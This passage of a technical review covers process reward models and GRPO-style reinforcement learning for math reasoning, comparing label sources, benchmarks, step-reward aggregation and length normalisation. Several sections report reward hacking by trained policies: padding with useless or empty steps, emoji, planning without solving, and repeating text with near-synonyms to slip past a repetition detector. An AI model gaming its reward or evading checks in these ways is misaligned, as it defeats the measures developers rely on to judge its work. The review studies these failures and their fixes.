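The Qwen team trained PRMs on Monte Carlo labels, on labels from a language model acting as judge, and on PRM800K, then tested them in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, which covered seven benchmarks, each PRM chose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. The other test was ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of solutions to problems ranging from school to Olympiad level, in which the scorer must locate the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the scorer locates the error in a faulty solution and how often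 it approves a sound one, so a scorer that approves everything gets zero.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Among the last three rows, the two tests give opposite rankings. Human labels gave by far the best error detection from the least data, and they still did best on problems much harder than the MATH problems they came from. On Omni-MATH, the Olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, the F1 scores were 44.3 for human labels, 36.1 for the judge and 19.8 for the team's Monte Carlo labels. Monte Carlo labels came first only on GSM8K, where the problems are so easy that a sound step nearly always leads to the right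 answer.

The Omni-MATH results also show both errors of Monte Carlo labelling. The PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo data made the same kind of error as in the unit-price problem, accepting only 54.4% of the sound solutions, against 86.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors.

The Monte Carlo and judge labels from the team's own data cover the same solutions. PRM800K has different questions and solutions as well as different labels, so some of its lead may come from the questions and solutions. In the comparison on the same solutions, asking a model whether a step is right still did better than measuring how often completions from that step succeed.

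To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it matched one trained on all the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels clearly beat soft ones. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a soft label below 1 on a correct step trains the PRM to score correct steps too low. Their released PRMs, trained on filtered data, reached F1 scores of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, reached 87.9 when they just asked it to check each paragraph.

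### What best-of-N hides

The four PRMs' best-of-8 scores differ by at most 1.6 points, and all are lower than the 66.2 scored by a majority vote over the same eight answers. Best-of-N is a poor test of how well a PRM judges the validity of steps, because it counts only final answers.

Suppose the candidates are rollouts B, C and D, and only B has the right answer. A careful grader scores each solution by the product of its step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did. Every solution contains an invalid step, so all three score zero, and the grader has to pick at random and is right a third of the time. A scorer that ignores the reasoning and looks only for a plausible total picks B every time, so it does better in a best-of-N test even though it is worse at checking steps.

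Cases like B are common enough to matter. The Qwen team had people check solutions with right answers and found that a substantial share contained faulty steps, and that the share grew with the difficulty of the problems. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but faulty steps, the best PRM from outside the team found the error 27.8% of the time. The PRM the team trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time, and the team's other two PRMs reached 53.9% and 58.1%.

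The clearest evidence comes from the team's 72-billion-parameter outcome scorer, which was never meant to judge steps. It scored 68.9 on best-of-8, almost level with the 69.3 of the team's PRM of the same size, but 38.9 on ProcessBench, about half the PRM's 78.3. A developer who ran only best-of-8 would have concluded that the two scorers were about equally good.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that PRMs have drifted towards scoring answers because developers tune them on best-of-N. For four open PRMs, they found that the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so the step containing the answer often decided the ranking. This supports the claim that PRMs score answers, but it does not prove that the tuning is the cause. A PRM trained on value, meaning the chance that a solution will succeed, should often behave this way without any tuning, because that chance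 finally reaches zero when a failing solution states a wrong answer. Training on value also affects how developers should combine step scores. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum worked best for the others.

A test of validity therefore has to look at steps. ProcessBench does, but it tests only whether a scorer finds the first error, so it cannot penalize one for approving useless restatements. PRMBench (2025) has finer error categories. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model altered solutions to create PRMBench's errors, people verified the results, and the error types are grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. However, errors inserted on request may differ from those a policy makes by itself.

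### Progress under a second policy

Setlur and colleagues argue that a process reward should help the policy find right answers rather than measure the validity of its steps, and that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. They propose rewarding progress, measured under a separate policy they call the prover.

The prover has to differ from the policy in training, and the policy gradient shows why. With an outcome reward and a progress bonus of weight α, each step's update has the weight

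Q_π(s, a) + α · A_μ(s, a),

where π is the policy in training and μ the prover. If μ is π itself, the bonus is Q_π(s, a) minus a quantity that depends only on earlier text. That quantity has no effect on average, as the previous section showed, so the expected update is just the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + α. Measuring a policy's own progress can reduce noise, which is what VinePPO does, but it adds no new direction.

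A step's measured progress also depends on the prover's strength. It is zero for every step if the prover can solve the problem from any point or always fails. Setlur and colleagues get provers of intermediate strength by letting a policy make K attempts and keeping the best. If the best attempt is always identified correctly, a success rate of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance on a hard problem from 2% to 5%. With K = 4, the prover's success rate rises from 7.8% to 18.5%, so the measured progress is almost 11 points instead of 3. With K = 256, it rises from 99.4% to nearly 100%, a gain of only about 0.6 points.

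Their theorem, which assumes exact values and an idealised update, gives two conditions for a useful prover. The prover's progress scores must vary across the steps the policy might write, and they must not conflict too strongly with the policy's own scores. A prover weaker than the policy can meet both conditions.

The experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. Sampling completions during training would take too much computation, so the team trained a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict progress. With the 2B and 9B models, reinforcement learning with the PAV bonus ended more than 7 points above training on outcomes alone. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had gained only 1 or 2 points over outcome scorers. The 2B model was the best prover for both, although the policies in training overtook it within a few updates. Training with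 the bonus also reached the same accuracy with about one-sixth as many training samples, not counting the completions needed to train the PAV. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, this kind of extra computation outweighed the benefit of measured credit, although a PAV requires it only once and not at every update.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, score steps without using completions. After each step, they measure the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to the reference answer, and they reward the step only if this value exceeds its previous high for that solution. A step that lowers the value is not penalized, and the recovery from it is rewarded only if it passes the previous high. In single runs with 3-billion-parameter models, their full method beat GRPO on all eight datasets, by 2.2 to 11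 points. However, the method also included fine-tuning on the policy's own correct solutions, and its objective gives every reasoning token in a solution the same reward, the sum of the step rewards. The results are therefore weak evidence about crediting individual steps.

### Tying each score to the outcome

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) is a way of making step scores add up to a prediction about the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer yield the right answer. For each step t, the model predicts h(t), the probability that the step enters a wrong state given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t is then

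S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t)),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). Over a solution of T steps, the rewards sum to log S(T), the logarithm of the predicted probability that the answer is right. If a solution has two steps with h values of 1/3 and 1/4, S(2) is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and the rewards are about −0.41 and −0.29.

Training uses two labels for each solution: whether the answer was right and, if not, which step first entered a wrong state. In a best-of-128 test, the scorer chose a right answer for 38.2% of problems when trained without location labels, 47.6% with location labels for a tenth of the available data, and 56.6% with all the location labels.

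CRM measures something closer to value than to validity. It defines a solution that reaches the right answer as having no wrong states, so it counts every step of B as sound. Its labels for where a wrong state occurs come from Math-Shepherd, so in practice a wrong state is one from which the sampled completions failed.

Still, S(t) is not quite the value, because it measures the damage so far but not the difficulty of what remains. Zhang, Shan and colleagues describe it as the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer, but before the first step S is 1, even for a policy that fails half the time. After that, S can only stay level or fall, even when a good opening raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3.

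The test results are encouraging but uneven. All the scorers in the main comparisons were trained on the same data. In best-of-8 on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, a 3-billion-parameter CRM scorer reached 53.0%, below an ordinary PRM's 54.2%. With 128 candidates, the CRM scorer led, 56.6% to 54.6%. CRM's advantage was larger in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A 7-billion-parameter CRM scorer reached 64.1% on MATH500 there, compared with 61.1% for its closest rival.

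Trained by reinforcement learning with CRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, against 43.7% with an answer checker alone and 36.9% with an ordinary PRM. Much of the lead over the answer checker comes from the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition exam, where the model solved 13 problems with CRM and 9 with the answer checker. It solved 10 when trained with both, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

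With the ordinary PRM, the reward climbed while accuracy fell and the outputs filled with repetition. CRM avoided this but lost its advantage when 1 − h replaced log(1 − h), so how the step rewards add up matters as much as what each one predicts. Although the paper describes training without ground truth, CRM still needs known answers at an earlier stage, because Math-Shepherd's labels depend on an answer key.

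### Search, training and auditing

A search program should choose which partial solutions to continue by their value under the policy that will continue them, because a valid step may lead to a method that this policy can't finish. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues make the same argument after testing their PRMs in a search that took the highest-scoring of eight candidates at each step. Their 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 66.6%, about the same as the 66.5% reached when an outcome scorer chose among eight finished solutions.

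Adding progress to value helps when the search can keep only a few partial solutions. Among candidates that extend the same text, value and progress give the same ranking, because progress subtracts the same amount from each candidate's value. The rankings can differ when candidates extend different texts. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which ranking by value keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position and drops one that raised it by 0.20 from a weaker position. In their experiments with the 9B model, beam search on a mixture of value and progress needed about an eighth of the computation that value alone did.

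For training towards right answers, the strongest argument is for adding a reward for progress, measured under a suitable prover, to the outcome reward. Rewarding validity encourages steps that are true but unnecessary, and rewarding value can encourage steps that make no progress. When Setlur and colleagues used the values of a strong prover as the reward, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solve it. Their evidence comes from one family of small models on one kind of problem, so it is a better reason to try progress rewards than to rely on them. If the developer also wants sound methods, the reward has to include some measure of validity as well, because A and B get the same progress score under any prover. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues say that how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning remains unexplored.

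An auditor needs to measure validity, because an audit checks whether the reasoning holds, including in solutions with correct answers, and value doesn't reveal flawed reasoning in those. Human labels and a capable model acting as judge are better sources, and the auditor should test any scorer on the steps themselves. Monte Carlo labels are still useful as a cross-check on a judge, since the two tend to fail for different reasons.

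## Why adding up step scores invites reward hacking

Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the solution. If the scores measure validity, a policy can get more reward by writing more valid steps, even when they don't help solve the problem.

The careful grader from the pen example gives 1 to each valid step and 0 to each invalid one, so rollout A totals 2 and B totals 1. If the policy opens B with three true restatements, such as "3 pens cost 2 dollars", each one earns 1, and B beats A by 4 to 2.

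| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B with three restatements | 4 | 4/5 | 0 |
| One restatement and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The problem remains even with an added outcome reward of 1 for a right answer, because A would total 3, while C with three restatements would total 4 despite its wrong answer. It also remains if the scores are standardised, as *DeepSeekMath* does. With the padded B in the group, 7 of the 11 steps are valid, so each valid step has a standardised score of about 0.76 and each invalid one about −1.32. The first restatement in B then has an advantage of 1.70, compared with 1.51 for A's opening step.

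Averaging the step scores limits the gain from padding, but padding still raises B's score from 1/2 to 4/5. Taking the minimum keeps B's score at 0 however much the policy pads it, but it also gives a single true sentence the same score as a complete solution.

### Padding in real training

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of padding in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems and added a PRM's step scores to a reward for right answers. The model's accuracy on MATH was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training with only the reward for right answers. With the PRM scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions and kept falling in later passes.

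The solutions filled up with short steps that didn't help solve the problem, and eventually with single words and emoji. In one solution, the PRM gave 0.98 to a step about understanding the pattern, 0.12 to "Step ready" and 0.13 to "Step nothing". Because every score was positive, even the empty steps raised the total, which reached 146.42.

Standardising the scores only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. Gao and colleagues also tested averaging and a fixed penalty per step on solutions they had padded by repeating the last sentence. With enough repetitions, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both methods.

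### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. In the usual method, the return of step t, meaning the reward used to judge it, is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the process reward and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest-scoring step, w, instead:

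Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

PURE gives the worst step's score to that step and to every step before it, because those steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing. Developers already use the lowest step score to score a whole solution in best-of-N, so PURE applies the same rule in training.

PURE doesn't require new code for the returns. It multiplies each reward by a weight before the usual addition:

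rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight, and the ordinary sum with γ = 1 becomes the minimum-form return. At the team's setting of T = 0.1, the padded B totals about 0.0002 and A totals 1.

In one nine-step rollout from training, the first three steps plan a solution, and the other six carry it out with some mistakes. Under summing, before any baseline is subtracted, the planning steps have advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative advantages. The first solution step scored well, but the mistakes after it made its return negative. An update on this rollout teaches the model to plan more and solve less. Under the minimum form, all nine advantages are negative, and the first incorrect step gets the largest penalty.

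The team trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it on three models, with about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared three settings: PRM scores alone, an answer checker alone, and PRM scores with an answer checker for a random tenth of the problems. These are the average accuracies over five benchmarks, using the minimum form for the PRM scores:

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Checker only | PRM and 10% checker |
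|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

When the scores were summed instead, training collapsed at step 25, with or without the answer checker. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30, well below its score before training.

With the minimum form, the models trained on PRM scores matched the checker-only accuracy on MATH-500 with about 30% as many training steps. The step count leaves out the human labels and the computation needed to train and run the PRM, so the method may not save resources overall.

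Adding the answer checker for a tenth of the problems raised the averages by 2 to 4 points over PRM scores alone. The best result, 53.3, depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the mixed setting scored 82.5% and the other two settings each scored 60%. Over the remaining four benchmarks, the mixed setting led the answer checker by only about 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were spread more evenly across benchmarks.

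### How the policies exploited the scores

Cheng and colleagues saw three kinds of reward hacking. In one, a model planned without solving the problem. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps, each with its own heading, on which identities to use and never calculated anything.

Another reward hack came from the baseline. When the team subtracted the group's average score per step, solutions with more steps lost more. Blank lines marked the boundaries between steps, so the policy stopped writing them and produced the whole solution as one long step. A baseline calculated per token avoided this.

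In the third, the model wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This eventually happened in every run that used only PRM scores, even with the minimum form, and it began at training step 270 in the run the team plotted. The minimum doesn't prevent it because a response with no bad step, like the lone restatement about pens, can score well without solving anything. The team also points out that the PRM reads from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on whether anything follows it.

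Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main runs, but training collapsed in a run where the team doubled the weight of the process rewards. Up to step 360, the most repetitive solutions had wrong answers and did no visible harm. At step 361, long, repetitive solutions with right answers began to appear and received full reward from the answer checker. Accuracy collapsed by step 365.

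The team tried giving these solutions a reward of 0, but this helped little because their detector flagged identical stretches of text, and the policy learned to repeat itself using near-synonyms.

### Step rewards that preserve the best policy

Researchers studied extra rewards long before they trained language models to reason. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two standard failures. A bicycle-riding program rewarded for balance as well as for reaching its destination may learn to ride in circles. A soccer robot rewarded for getting the ball may keep touching it, because those rewards add up to more than the reward for a goal.

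Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid such problems. Their solution starts with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The extra reward for an action a that leads from state s to state s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a solution with n steps add up to

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s_end) − Φ(sₙ)] = Φ(s_end) − Φ(s₁).

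Every term in between cancels. If Φ is zero at the end of every solution, the total is −Φ(s₁). This depends only on the question, so it shifts the reward for every solution to that question by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal.

Validity scores are not potential-based, since they total 2 for A and 4 for the padded B. A potential-based reward could give 1 to each restatement only if later steps received negative rewards that cancelled those gains, and validity scores are never negative.

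Progress scores telescope, as the exact credits in the pen rollouts did, so padding a solution with extra steps doesn't raise the total. But from any step onward, summed progress differs from the outcome reward only by a number fixed by the earlier text, so adding it doesn't change the direction of the expected update. Setlur and colleagues do change the direction, because they credit each step only with its own progress and not with the progress of later steps. Their updates therefore fall outside the 1999 guarantee.

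The guarantee also limits what shaping can achieve: it can speed up learning, but it can't break the tie between A and B.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that keep the sum but limit what padding can add to it. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each PRM score and caps the result at zero:

r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0).

With η = 1/2, valid steps about pens earn 0 and invalid ones earn −1/2. A totals 0, and B totals −1/2 with or without restatements. The policy can lose reward by making mistakes but can't gain any by adding safe steps.

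Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with K steps:

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1; r′ₖ = rₖ for k = K − 1; r′ₖ = 0 for k = K.

These rewards also telescope, so the total from step k onward is rₖ. Each step before the last is therefore judged by its own score plus the reward for a right answer. The total over the whole solution is the first step's score, which is bounded but varies between solutions, so Delta lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

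Delta also ignores the last step's score, on the grounds that the answer checker already covers that step. B's invalid subtraction is its last step, so B ties with A again.

Each repair stopped the collapse. On MATH, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct reached 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% when rewarded only for right answers. Across six models, adding the PRM with both repairs changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the model always chose its most probable token, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when it sampled at random. In these runs, the repaired PRM contributed little beyond the answer checker.

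### The cost of relying on the worst score

The minimum form discards much of the information that step scores were meant to provide. Suppose a policy writes 12 / 3 = 3, then corrects the slip and reaches the right answer. The slip has the lowest score, so the correction and everything after it get a return of zero. The policy learns to avoid the slip but gets no credit from the PRM for correcting it. If a solution contains two separate mistakes, the one with the slightly higher score has almost no effect on training until the policy stops making the other.

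The PRM's errors also matter more with the minimum than with the sum. If the PRM wrongly rejects one sound step in a 20-step solution, the sum falls by a twentieth, but the minimum falls to the mistaken score. Suppose a PRM rejects 2% of sound steps at random. A flawless 10-step solution avoids a false rejection 82% of the time, and a flawless 50-step solution only 36% of the time. The minimum would therefore favor short solutions even if the PRM's error rate per step didn't depend on length.

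PURE's temperature softens this a little, because steps with nearly equal scores share the weight. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 45.6% at T = 0.1, but 42.8% both at T = 0.01, which is almost a strict minimum, and at T = 1. However, the runs were short and some of the benchmarks were small.

### Learning from outcomes which step failed

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use a softened version of the same rule to train the PRM itself. Their method, LCA, trains on whether each solution's final answer was right, without step labels. It assumes that a solution is right only if every step is right.

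For each partial solution ending at step t, the PRM predicts pₜ, the probability that it contains an error. LCA combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

P = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/T) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/T).

Training pushes P towards 1 if the final answer was wrong and towards 0 if it was right. Suppose the PRM gives 0.1 to C's opening and 0.9 to C with its multiplication error. At T = 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69, and P is 0.65. A very low temperature would bring P close to the maximum score, 0.9, and a very high one would bring it close to the average, 0.5.

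C's wrong answer pushes both probabilities up, but the higher one has more weight. The opening 12 / 3 = 4 also appears in A and B, whose right answers push its probability back down. Over many solutions, the multiplication error should end up with the blame. The team's proof that this works in principle requires a low enough temperature and assumes that error-free beginnings don't appear overwhelmingly in failed solutions.

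The team tried using the plain maximum, which seems simpler, but the PRM turned into an outcome scorer, with useful predictions only at the final step. This happened because the last partial solution is the whole solution, so it is enough to predict the outcome. LCA's weights always leave earlier steps some influence.

The team trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions without the step labels. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, LCA reached an average F1 score of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best of five rival methods and 27.8 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. However, LCA trailed at least one rival on the two hardest parts of the benchmark. In best-of-N tests on solutions from three other models, it averaged 55.2%, compared with 54.2% for the best rival.

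These scores are still far below the 56.5 that the Qwen team's PRM reached with human step labels. One reason is that LCA trains the PRM to treat invalid steps as sound when the answer is right, as it does with the subtraction in B.

Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remove it in one experiment. They reduced human step labels to one label per solution, which recorded whether any step was wrong. A 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on these labels nearly matched one trained on all the step labels. This suggests that the main obstacle may be treating a right answer as proof of valid reasoning, rather than the difficulty of locating the bad step. However, the model and data also differed from those in the main experiment, so the comparison isn't controlled. The team has not used LCA to train a policy, and they list reward hacking as a difficulty in doing so.

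### Mixing step and answer rewards in a small model

Another way to keep a process reward bounded is to reward the proportion of steps that are correct. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) used this approach to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. A program compared each calculation with those in the reference solution and rewarded the share that matched. It penalized solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

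| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test questions |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |

The process reward used more information than the outcome reward, since it drew on the reference steps and not only the answer. The mixture with 10% process reward did worse than outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflict in this mixture, but each result comes from a single training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

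The paper's results on reasoning quality contradict the claim in its abstract that process-only training produces more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference than outcome-only training does. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of process-only solutions had valid reasoning, compared with 40% of outcome-only solutions. Process-only solutions also differed more from the reference length, by an average of 6.5 steps compared with 3.6. The mixture with 90% process reward had the highest share of solutions with valid reasoning, at 60%, which was about two solutions more than the untrained model's 56%.

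## How the training rule favours some solutions over others

Even when the answer checker makes no mistakes, GRPO can bias the model towards some solutions over others. It gives rollouts more or less weight depending on their length, the difficulty of the question, or how probable each solution already was.

### Long solutions

GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout before it averages over the rollouts in the group. If rollout i has advantage Aᵢ and |yᵢ| tokens, each token counts in proportion to

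Aᵢ / |yᵢ|.

Suppose solution C takes 100 tokens and solution D takes 400. Both are wrong and have an advantage of −1. Dividing that by length gives each token of C −0.01 and each token of D −0.0025, a quarter of the penalty. Among correct solutions, the shorter one gets more reinforcement per token.

The true gradient of the expected reward contains no division by length. With the division, and leaving aside the standard deviation and the cap on updates, the expected update follows the gradient of the average of

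(R − p) / |y|,

where R is the rollout's reward and p is the policy's success rate, held fixed during the update. At p = 1/2, a right solution scores +0.005 if it has 100 tokens and +0.00125 if it has 400. A wrong one scores −0.005 or −0.00125. The policy can therefore raise its average by shortening right solutions or lengthening wrong ones, without answering any more questions correctly. A baseline such as p normally cancels out on average, but here it doesn't, because GRPO divides it by a length that depends on text the policy has yet to write.

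### Easy and hard questions

If a share p of a group's rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, their variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

and their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies the question's advantages by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p = 1/2 and 3.02 when p = 1/8 or 7/8.

Considering those factors alone overstates the effect. Without the division, right rollouts have an advantage of 1 − p and wrong ones −p, so the group's update is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average directions of the right and wrong rollouts. With the division, the multiplier becomes √(p(1 − p)), as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive in *Balanced Aggregation*.

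| Success rate | Multiplier without the division | Multiplier with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1/8 | 0.109 | 0.331 |

The question that the policy solves half the time still has the most influence, but the division raises the harder question's influence from 44% to 66% of that level.

With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to maximizing the sum of 2·arcsin(√p) over all questions instead of the sum of p, where p is the policy's success rate on a question. Raising a success rate from 10% to 15% then counts about one and a half times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%. A developer who cares most about hard questions might want that, but the formula gives the same extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right.

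The division also discards information when the size of the advantage matters. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to sample outcomes with the probabilities they state. It omits the division because the size of the advantage measures how far the model is from matching those probabilities.

### Removing the divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing both divisions. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the group's mean reward but divides only by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed.

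They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, solutions grew longer as the reward rose, much as they had for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong solutions were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Many researchers had taken R1-Zero's growing solutions as a sign of developing reasoning. These results suggest that GRPO's division by length caused part of the growth.

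Liu and colleagues found the same division in the PPO code of five open-source training projects, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, still divides by the standard deviation but averages over all the tokens in a group, so every token has the same weight, whatever the length of its solution. The DAPO team objected that GRPO's average taught the policy too little from good long solutions and penalised long stretches of gibberish too lightly.

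Huang and colleagues object that averaging over all tokens creates its own imbalance. If A, B and C each have 100 tokens and D has 400, the wrong solutions average 250 tokens and the right ones 100, so the wrong ones get 2.5 times the weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, claims that token averaging rewards length regardless of correctness. It recommends going back to GRPO's average, which Liu and colleagues identified as the source of the bias.

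The guide's explanation doesn't fit the mathematics. The true gradient also adds up contributions token by token, so D naturally contributes four times as many terms as C. For a given group, DAPO's token average is proportional to the sum that Dr. GRPO uses before the standard deviation enters. The expected Dr. GRPO update follows the expected reward, which doesn't depend on length. (DAPO does give less weight to questions whose solutions are long overall, because it divides by the group's total length.)

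Still, an update that is right on average can be unstable. A few very long failures can dominate a batch, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but making gradients noisier. Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called balanced aggregation, which averages over tokens separately for right and wrong solutions, then weights the two averages by the number of solutions in each group.

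### How much the corrections matter

The corrections have had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. When the DAPO team added their techniques one at a time to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, token averaging raised its 2024 AIME score from 41 to 42, and replacing questions whose rollouts were all right or all wrong then raised it to 50. The team valued token averaging more for steadier training and healthier growth in response length.

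Huang and colleagues compared the three averages on two models and two sets of training questions. These are the accuracies at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Model and training questions | GRPO's average | Token average | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
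| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

According to the abstract, balanced aggregation consistently improves final performance over the other two methods, but GRPO's average beat it in the first row. At each run's peak, the three methods were within 1.4 points of one another in all four settings, and balanced aggregation led in only two.

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared GRPO's averaging with token averaging. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO's averaging scored 16.5% and token averaging 12.2%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored higher depended on the learning rate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested Dr. GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, its accuracy on GSM8K was 52.9% in one run and 54.4% in another, compared with 52.6% for ordinary GRPO. The average gain was smaller than the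 difference between the two runs.

These 2026 tests used small models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) had earlier studied scale by estimating the performance ceiling that each recipe would approach with more training. An average that gives each question equal weight had the highest ceiling. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch was only marginally better than dividing by each question's own standard deviation or not dividing at all. Fixing the numerical precision of part of the calculation raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

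Normalization may matter more for agents. *GAGPO* (2026) trained models on simulated household tasks and online shopping, and found that removing normalization hurt performance more than any other change tested. Its method computes advantages for individual steps, so the result may not apply to ordinary GRPO. For written mathematics, the evidence supports using Dr. GRPO to avoid needlessly long wrong answers, but not to reliably increase the number of correct ones.

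### Penalties for length

Developers also put length into the reward on purpose. The DAPO team gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then added this penalty for a solution of |y| tokens:

- 0 if |y| ≤ 16,384;
- (16,384 − |y|) / 4,096 if 16,384 < |y| ≤ 20,480;
- −1 if |y| > 20,480.

A right solution with 18,432 tokens therefore earns 1/2. The penalty discourages rambling, but it also falls on problems that need a long solution.

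The alternatives have biases too. Training has to cut solutions off at some maximum length, and counting every cut-off solution as wrong penalizes sound reasoning that reached the limit. Leaving these solutions out of training avoids that, and it raised DAPO's AIME score from 30 to 36, but training then does less to discourage solutions that run past the limit. Later in DAPO's series of changes, adding a penalty that increases gradually as solutions approach the limit raised the score from 38 to 41.

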